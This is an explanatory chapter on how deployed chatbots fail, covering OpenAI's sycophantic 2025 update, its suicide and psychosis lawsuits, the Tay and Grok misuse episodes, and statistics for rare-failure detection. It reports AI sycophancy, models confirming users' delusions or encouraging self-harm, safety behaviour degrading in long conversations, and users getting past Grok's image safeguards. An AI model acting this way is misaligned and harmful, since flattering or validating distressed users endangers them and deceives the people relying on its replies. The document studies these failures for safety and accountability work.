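The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release specifically measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests included questions about suicide and health but focused mostly on harm by malicious users. A person who wants to hear that his plan is brilliant isn't malicious, so such tests would not identify him as a threat.

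In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they preferred and how much they used ChatGPT. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings, so a test that counted those ratings was not an independent check and would favor a model that had learned to please people.

Even if distressed users had rated the update badly, they would barely have changed the average. Suppose each version goes to 100,000 users who each rate one reply, and 80% of ratings are positive. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated, each group includes 70 of them. If all 70 gave the new version a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, its approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Chance alone can produce a difference of 0.35 points between groups of this size. And a person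 with a delusion may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms it.

A short test also misses harm that takes months to develop, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in its first explanation that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good test scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

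The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because a company that stopped every update when a few testers felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples before releasing the update, and used them to quickly test whether the new version agreed with bad ideas more often than the old one did.

### An early-tester phase and the limits of staged release

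OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test looks good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its offline and A/B tests. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the new version and comment on it before release.

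An alpha phase is a form of staged release, in which developers give a system to larger and larger groups of users and check it before each step. The April update had gone from OpenAI's staff to a small A/B test and then to everyone within two days. More steps would limit how many people a bad version reaches, but a small first group contains few users of any rare kind. The chance that it contains none follows the same formula as the chance of a clean test, with users in place of queries.

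The table applies OpenAI's later estimates to random groups of different sizes.

| Size of first group | Expected users with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) | Expected users with signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) | Chance of nobody with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 70 | 150 | practically zero |

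A test group of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting harm to such users takes a much larger group. If the new version seriously harms one in 100 of them in a week, the company needs about 430,000 users for a 95% chance of at least one case that week, and someone still has to recognise it.

Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample when the goal is to reach people in a crisis, who are unlikely to sign up to test software. Volunteers' comments could still have helped in April 2025, because a volunteer can write that the model praises everything she says, which a thumbs-up button can't record.

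ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even a cautious release to 1% of them would have included about 3,500 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, at the rate reported later. For a company this large, including enough of these users is easier than finding their conversations and judging whether the replies made things worse. Developers can look for harmful replies before release by working with clinicians to write difficult test conversations, or by replaying old conversations with the new model.

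### How many users show signs of distress

After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The change in requests was a covariate shift, because more grieving people were now writing but they needed the same careful replies as before.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users were affected. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

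| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The shares are smaller when counted by message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in 0.05%.

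Journalists were still using the same percentages in 2026. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. The same rate would give 1.8 million for December's 1.2 billion users, but only if the newer users resemble those of 2025. OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved and its users changed.

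The estimates also depend heavily on small errors in detection. A detector has a sensitivity s, the share of people at risk whom it flags, and a false-positive rate f, the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. If b is the true share of users at risk, the share it flags is

s · b + f · (1 − b)

Suppose OpenAI's detector flagged 0.15% of users. If it finds everyone at risk but also flags 0.1% of other users, the true share is only about 0.05%, or 400,000 people. If it never flags anyone by mistake but misses half of those at risk, the true share is 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, but its announcement doesn't give the share of at-risk users the detector finds or the share of other users it flags by mistake.

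Outside researchers can't settle the question without access to conversations. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' deliberate secrecy for much of what clinicians and policymakers don't know. Even an exact count of users in distress would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed or helped, because many were in distress before they wrote to it. To learn that, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

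### Long conversations

Some distressed users talk to ChatGPT for months. NPR obtained nearly 1,800 pages of messages between Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, and a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, before the flattering update. Neither her family nor her human therapist knew she was suicidal.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI said parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. The same model may respond safely again in a new conversation, so the training has not been permanently undone.

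This probably happens because a model's input includes the conversation so far as well as the latest message. After several hundred messages, this input may look very different from the short exchanges that developers mostly use in training and tests, a case of covariate shift. The input also includes the model's own earlier replies. If the model has gone along with a user's belief that strangers are following him for an hour, continuing to do so fits the preceding text better than a sudden objection.

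Long conversations also give rare failures more chances to occur. OpenAI later reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. These figures come from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. If failures were independent, only 5% of conversations with 20 replies would have no failures at the 86% rate. At the 99% rate, 82% of them would have none, as would 37% of conversations with 100 replies. One bad reply probably makes another more likely, so failures would affect fewer conversations than these calculations suggest but occur several times in each.

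### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed instructions and encouraged him. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused his death. It argues that he broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

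OpenAI's court filing also calls the 16-year-old's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable", which is difficult to accept. The company says it had been training its models since early 2023 to respond to people who want to hurt themselves, so it had foreseen such users. A distressed 16-year-old can hardly be expected to follow terms of service. Whether ChatGPT caused his death is a separate and much harder question.

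Many of the cases are now before one judge in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes them in its *Case Update* as lawsuits over GPT-4o. There were 12 cases at first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of them, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December 2026 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

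The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company that was not careless can still be liable for a defective product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which this standard would not apply. The families say it is a product and that putting emotional closeness before safety was a design defect.

Some of the alleged harm happened after OpenAI withdrew the April update. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's lawsuit continue alongside a separate state case for his mother's estate. The judge did not decide whether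 ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, half a year after OpenAI announced its improvements. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had convinced his son that a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). According to the complaint, the conversations turned dark after the boy mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and when he later wrote openly about suicide, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. A safeguard that looks for words about self-harm could miss the beginning of such a conversation, which might resemble homework, but should detect the later messages.

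State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also present sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* that Oregon filed a $2 billion suit in November.

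Lawsuits show what can go wrong, but not how often, because they come from the worst outcomes. Conversations that helped, such as one in which ChatGPT persuaded a user to call a friend, don't lead to lawsuits.

### Test results after the fixes

OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. All the results below are the company's own. The first two columns of figures show the share of replies that met OpenAI's definition of desired behaviour on sets of deliberately difficult conversations.

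| Kind of conversation | August version of GPT-5 | October version | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% |

In test conversations involving psychosis, mania or delusions, the share of undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The estimated reduction in real use was 65%. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind.

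Part of the difference comes from OpenAI's choice of test conversations. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the sets around cases its existing models were handling badly. The August score was therefore bound to be low, and 27% doesn't mean ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of ordinary conversations about mental health. For the same reason, the test could miss a new weakness in conversations the old model handled well.

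OpenAI also defined the desired behaviour, trained the model to show it and used other language models to grade the results. Even the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the replies they rated. The model followed OpenAI's definition much more closely than before, but finding out whether users are better off would require following them. These tests assessed only the model's replies, unlike the British trial of medical chatbots, which measured what users concluded.

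OpenAI released the August version before the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance existed. It later ran them on that version, then added both topics to its standard testing for later releases, the kind of change it had promised in May. On a test of factual questions, the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52% with the October update, though the update may not have caused the rise.

Some outside evidence suggests that the newer models are safer. According to Digital Trends, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired, and the research organisation Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These studies do not establish how often the newer models fail with real users.

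### Carrying context into later conversations

A safeguard that looks only at the current conversation can miss a danger that the user revealed earlier. A woman might ask for help with a letter telling her sister how much she has meant to her. This is an ordinary request by itself, but if she said in a conversation yesterday that she wanted to die, it may be a goodbye letter. The right response depends on information the safeguard no longer has, just as a Waymo car's right response depended on a police officer hidden by traffic.

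In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to other people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a model trained for the purpose writes a note when a conversation contains such signs. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation. ChatGPT can then ask how the user is, refuse to give dangerous details or direct the user to help.

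In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, a set of updates improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The announcement doesn't include the rates before the updates. If 50% means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before, so at least a third of responses in these difficult tests did not count as safe.

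If a note is mistaken, ChatGPT could carry the same misunderstanding into many conversations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some may contain errors. For example, ChatGPT might treat a novelist cautiously for weeks because she wrote in the voice of a suicidal character. OpenAI reports that people had no clear preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. But few users would have a note, so that average could hide the same sort of problem that the A/B test of April 2025 did.

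### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose OpenAI had an excellent detector for suicidal planning. It flags 99% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and only 1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). The base rate is 0.15%, so among a million users, 1,500 are at risk. The detector flags 1,485 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of alarms that are right is

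1,485 / (1,485 + 9,985) ≈ 13%

In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the probability that a flagged person is really at risk is

P(at risk | alarm) = s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

The result is close to that of the sepsis alert in Michigan, where 12% of alarms were correct, although this imaginary detector is far more accurate. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays, while only 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning. When a condition is this rare, even a small error rate among people without it produces more false alarms than correct ones.

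| False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are right | False alarms per week among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 60% | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 94% | 80,000 |

Lowering the false-positive rate is therefore very valuable, but doing it by raising the alarm threshold means missing more people at risk. Even at 99% sensitivity, the detector would miss 12,000 of 1.2 million such people a week.

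The rates in this calculation apply to a person over a week. If a detector instead had a 1% false-positive rate for each message, and its errors were independent, someone who sends 50 ordinary messages a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

A second check helps because it examines only the people flagged by the first detector, and 13% of them are at risk, a much higher base rate. If the second check recognises 90% of those at risk and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, 73% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the two checks together would still wrongly flag 400,000 people a week. The calculation also assumes that they make different mistakes, although two models might both mistake the same chapter of a novel for a confession.

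Human reviewers could make better judgements, but they could not review every alarm. With a 1% false-positive rate, the detector raises about 9.2 million alarms a week among 800 million users. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 19,000 people working full time. The reviewers would also read the private conversations of eight million users who were not at risk.

### What to do after an alarm

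An alarm that is right 13% of the time can still justify an intervention if mistakes do little harm. Let B be the benefit of intervening with someone at risk, C the harm of intervening with someone who isn't, and p the probability that the alarm is right. Intervening does more good than harm on average if

p · B > (1 − p) · C

With p at 13%, the benefit has to be at least 6.7 times the harm. Showing the number of a crisis line probably passes this test easily, since a user who doesn't need it loses only a few seconds. A more careful reply probably passes easily too, provided it doesn't become a refusal to talk. Sending the police to someone's home is harder to justify because it can frighten or endanger a person who was never at risk. It may also discourage others from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

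OpenAI's policy in August 2025 broadly followed this reasoning. ChatGPT directed suicidal users to crisis lines, and the company did not report them to the police, to protect their privacy. If its systems detected a plan to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or inform the police of an imminent threat.

As a response to a user in distress, alerting a parent falls somewhere between suggesting a crisis line and contacting the police. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began releasing in August 2026, can alert parents to dangerous conversations. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested it with more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts often came late or not at all, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account,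 and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The test is too small to establish a failure rate, but a delay of hours is itself a serious limitation in an emergency.

Planned violence is rarer still. If one user in a million were planning an attack, about one in 10,000 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. No police force could follow up such alarms without further review.

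The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 shows that after reviewing a user's account, a company must still decide what to do about it. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. Lawsuits by victims and witnesses allege that its investigators had found a credible threat and recommended reporting it, and that executives responsible for the company's public image overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision. In November it argued that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026).

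Because few alarms are correct, there is good reason not to report every flagged user, but that reason is weaker once trained staff have read the conversations. If the allegations are true, the staff's judgement had already made a real threat far more likely than the alarm alone did. Closing the account did not stop the alleged shooter from opening another and continuing to use ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

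## Chatbots opened to a social network: Tay and Grok

ChatGPT conversations are private, so a person who gets the chatbot to break its rules doesn't automatically show others how. Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok replied publicly on a social network, where people could see what others had got out of them. Both attracted users looking for ways to misuse them. Tay was posting racist messages within a day of its release in March 2016. Around New Year 2026, Grok produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks, many made from photographs of real women and some showing children.

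### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, now called X, on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine its conversation, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. Motherboard reported that in less than 24 hours Tay was denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Microsoft took Tay offline, and two days after the launch the company's head of research, Peter Lee, said it was "deeply sorry", according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

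Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small part of Tay's users, who had exploited a vulnerability. Durusau (2016), in *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?*, quotes him as saying that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that had not been abused this way. Motherboard found the comparison naive, since Twitter was well known for abusive language. Tay's users sent very different messages from XiaoIce's users, which is a covariate shift. There was also feedback shift, because Tay learned from its attackers and then repeated what it learned to everyone else.

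Microsoft concluded that it could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that developers have to improve such systems step by step with many people, often in public. MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reproduces this part of Lee's post. The conclusion is reasonable for new kinds of attack, but it is a much weaker excuse for a kind of abuse that others have already reported.

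### How many images Grok made

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, which xAI also owned at the time. Anyone could mention that account under a photograph and ask for a change, and Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. The company gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

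In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53% showed a person in very little clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and most of these people looked like women. Only 6% showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people in the images were probably ordinary users or minor celebrities. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Someone could therefore appear in an altered image without ever having used Grok.

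Requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. These counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis that also gives two estimates of how many of the images were sexualised, one by the newspaper and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group.

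| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. It found 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied their share of the sample to a total of 4.6 million.

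Different definitions help explain the gap between the estimates. The newspaper counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative, while CCDH counted everyone and treated ordinary swimwear as sexualised. Random sampling error can't explain the gap, because CCDH's 65%, based on 20,000 images, has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. Its three million is therefore not a count of images made without consent. Some early users seem to have been adult performers altering their own pictures.

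CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing among 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate, but it covered different dates and used different criteria. At Bouchaud's rate, 4.6 million images would still include nearly 7,000 of this kind.

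### How one success leads to others

If users acted independently, doubling the number of queries would double the misuse, and the share of queries that involve misuse would stay the same. That share can rise when users see and copy each other's results.

A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose k people see each successful misuse, and each of them copies it with probability q. One success then leads to k · q further successes on average, each of which leads to k · q more. The expected total, including the first, is

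1 + kq + (kq)² + (kq)³ + …

If kq is below 1, the chain dies out and the total is 1 / (1 − kq). If kq is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average, and misuse spreads until everyone in the network who is willing to copy it has done so.

The table uses invented numbers, with q at 0.4%. The last column adds a safeguard that blocks 30% of the copies.

| People who see each success (k) | kq | Total per original success | Total with the safeguard |
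|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 1.2 | keeps growing | 6.3 |

Suppose a network doubles in size and each image reaches 200 people instead of 100. The number of original successes doubles, and each now leads to a total of 5 instead of 1.7, so misuse rises sixfold and the rate per user triples. The safeguard's value also depends on the audience. Among independent users, it would prevent 30% of misuse. With an audience of 300, it stops unlimited growth, because blocking more than one copy in six brings kq below 1. An imperfect filter can therefore be very useful on a public network if the company installs it early.

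Some evidence suggests that people did copy each other on X. Researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, saw requests become more extreme as users in public threads built on each other's results. They called this "collaboration and competition", according to a summary on the website Zeale. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, so many people took part, although some were obsessive. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* describes one person who used Grok about 50 times on 3 January to sexualise women in workplace pictures and tagged one of the women, who has since deleted her account.

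However, the fourteenfold rise doesn't prove that misuse spread from user to user. Musk's posts reached a very large audience at once. If 50 million people saw an image and one in 10,000 copied it, there would be 5,000 copies even if nobody imitated those copies. The feature was also new, and the daily counts include harmless images. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which posts each user had seen before making a request.

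People don't copy everything they see online. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from apparent human and bot accounts. The awards did not make the recipients more active or increase their influence on others, and some awards from bots reduced both. But an award only offers praise, whereas a public Grok image showed other users that a request had worked, often with the request itself visible just above it. So q may well be higher for Grok images.

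Tests before release can't measure this spread if testers never see each other's results, because k is then zero. A forecast of misuse on a public network has to estimate how often users imitate each other as well as how often the model complies.

### How well the restrictions held

X first limited image generation on 8 January, eight days after Musk's posts, by restricting it to paying users. The number of images fell considerably. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the change "insulting" to victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service, according to PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026). In the model, a paywall lowers q because fewer of the people who see an image can copy it, but paying users can still make such images.

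About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for such images but still carried out some similar ones. The rule did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. Moving misuse from a public account to a private app makes k much smaller, so it probably slows imitation, but it doesn't help a woman whose picture somebody alters in private and sends to her colleagues.

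On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

When Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid and late January, it still produced sexualised images of people, even after a tester said that the person had seen the pictures and was crying. Some requests failed, often without an explanation, and Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. A generic error message does not show whether a safeguard worked or the software failed, so counting every failed request as a refusal would overstate how well the safeguards performed.

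In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. By October the company had barred British users of the separate Grok service from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Like Waymo's freeway restrictions, the ban removes a whole category of use, so the software no longer has to recognise each dangerous case within it.

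### Unforeseen or accepted

xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It puts the blame on users who try to get round its safeguards, and says that it closes accounts, notifies the police and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has sued users in at least three federal cases.

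Some evidence supports the view that nobody could have predicted harm on this scale. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even CCDH's chief executive, a severe critic, said that no earlier tool had Grok's distribution or ease of use. A fourteenfold rise in images could have surprised a company that expected misuse to grow in line with the number of users.

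But this kind of harm was already known, so xAI, unlike Microsoft in 2016, did not have to anticipate an unfamiliar attack. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, lists a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media, seven months before the surge, that Grok would undress women in pictures on X. An earlier Grok image generator had lacked most of the industry's standard safeguards, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*.

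Critics go further and argue that the company accepted the harm. Virginia's attorney general alleges that it removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The lawsuit cites Grok's published instructions to assume good intent and the marketing of a "spicy mode". It also alleges that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images, which suggests that safeguards were feasible.

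The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

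There is strong evidence that the company should have foreseen this kind of abuse, but weaker evidence that it deliberately accepted it. A company can offer sexual images of invented adults without wanting its users to undress real people, and a tiny safety team may reflect haste rather than a decision. Either could also explain why Grok was left out of the risk reports. Internal messages about the launch would be better evidence of intent than marketing slogans. No court had ruled on Virginia's allegations by early December 2026.

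By the first days of January, xAI no longer had to predict the harm, because the images were public and victims were complaining. The company could have switched the feature off, as Microsoft did with Tay, but it kept the feature open to everyone for several days. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in X's history, without mentioning the images.

### Regulators and courts

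Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue. In October, it said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X did, it must send X a provisional view and consider the reply before making a final decision. The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, and on 3 December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome.

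A court in Amsterdam acted faster, prohibiting Grok in March from creating child sexual abuse material or nude images of people without their consent. The order covers the platform as well as the developer, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each company. Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия* reports that the court found that users could get past the safeguards. The court relied partly on European data protection law.

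Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Its case covers what Grok produced and also accuses the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, including the January changes.

On 2 December the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, companies may not sell a system made for this purpose or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it, and nobody may use a system to create such images. The requirement for reasonable measures matters most for a general chatbot like Grok, because a regulator can apply it without proving that the company intended the abuse. Much will depend on what counts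 as "reasonable", and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services. Nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in pictures were still accessible in the EU that day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X.

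## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Under the EU's new rule on sexualised images, companies are expected to act before the harm occurs, which is easier if they can predict how often a system will fail. Ordinary tests are a weak guide, since by the rule of three even 1,000 queries without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposed a way to learn more from the same 1,000 queries. Their method measures how likely each query was to fail, not just whether it did, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to a much larger number.

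### How likely each query was to fail

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so its replies to the same query can vary. The query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a single reply shows a particular unwanted behaviour. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 9,990 times and complies 10 times, p is about 0.1%. A test that sends the request once will almost always record a refusal.

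Such small probabilities are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

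Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk. If p_1, …, p_n are the elicitation probabilities of n queries, then

worst-query risk = max(p_1, …, p_n)

behaviour frequency = share of queries with p > τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · … · (1 − p_n)

Worst-query risk is the chance that the most effective query produces the behaviour. Behaviour frequency counts the queries that produce the behaviour more often than a chosen threshold τ, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once if users send each query once. It can be high even when every query looks safe. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

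### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

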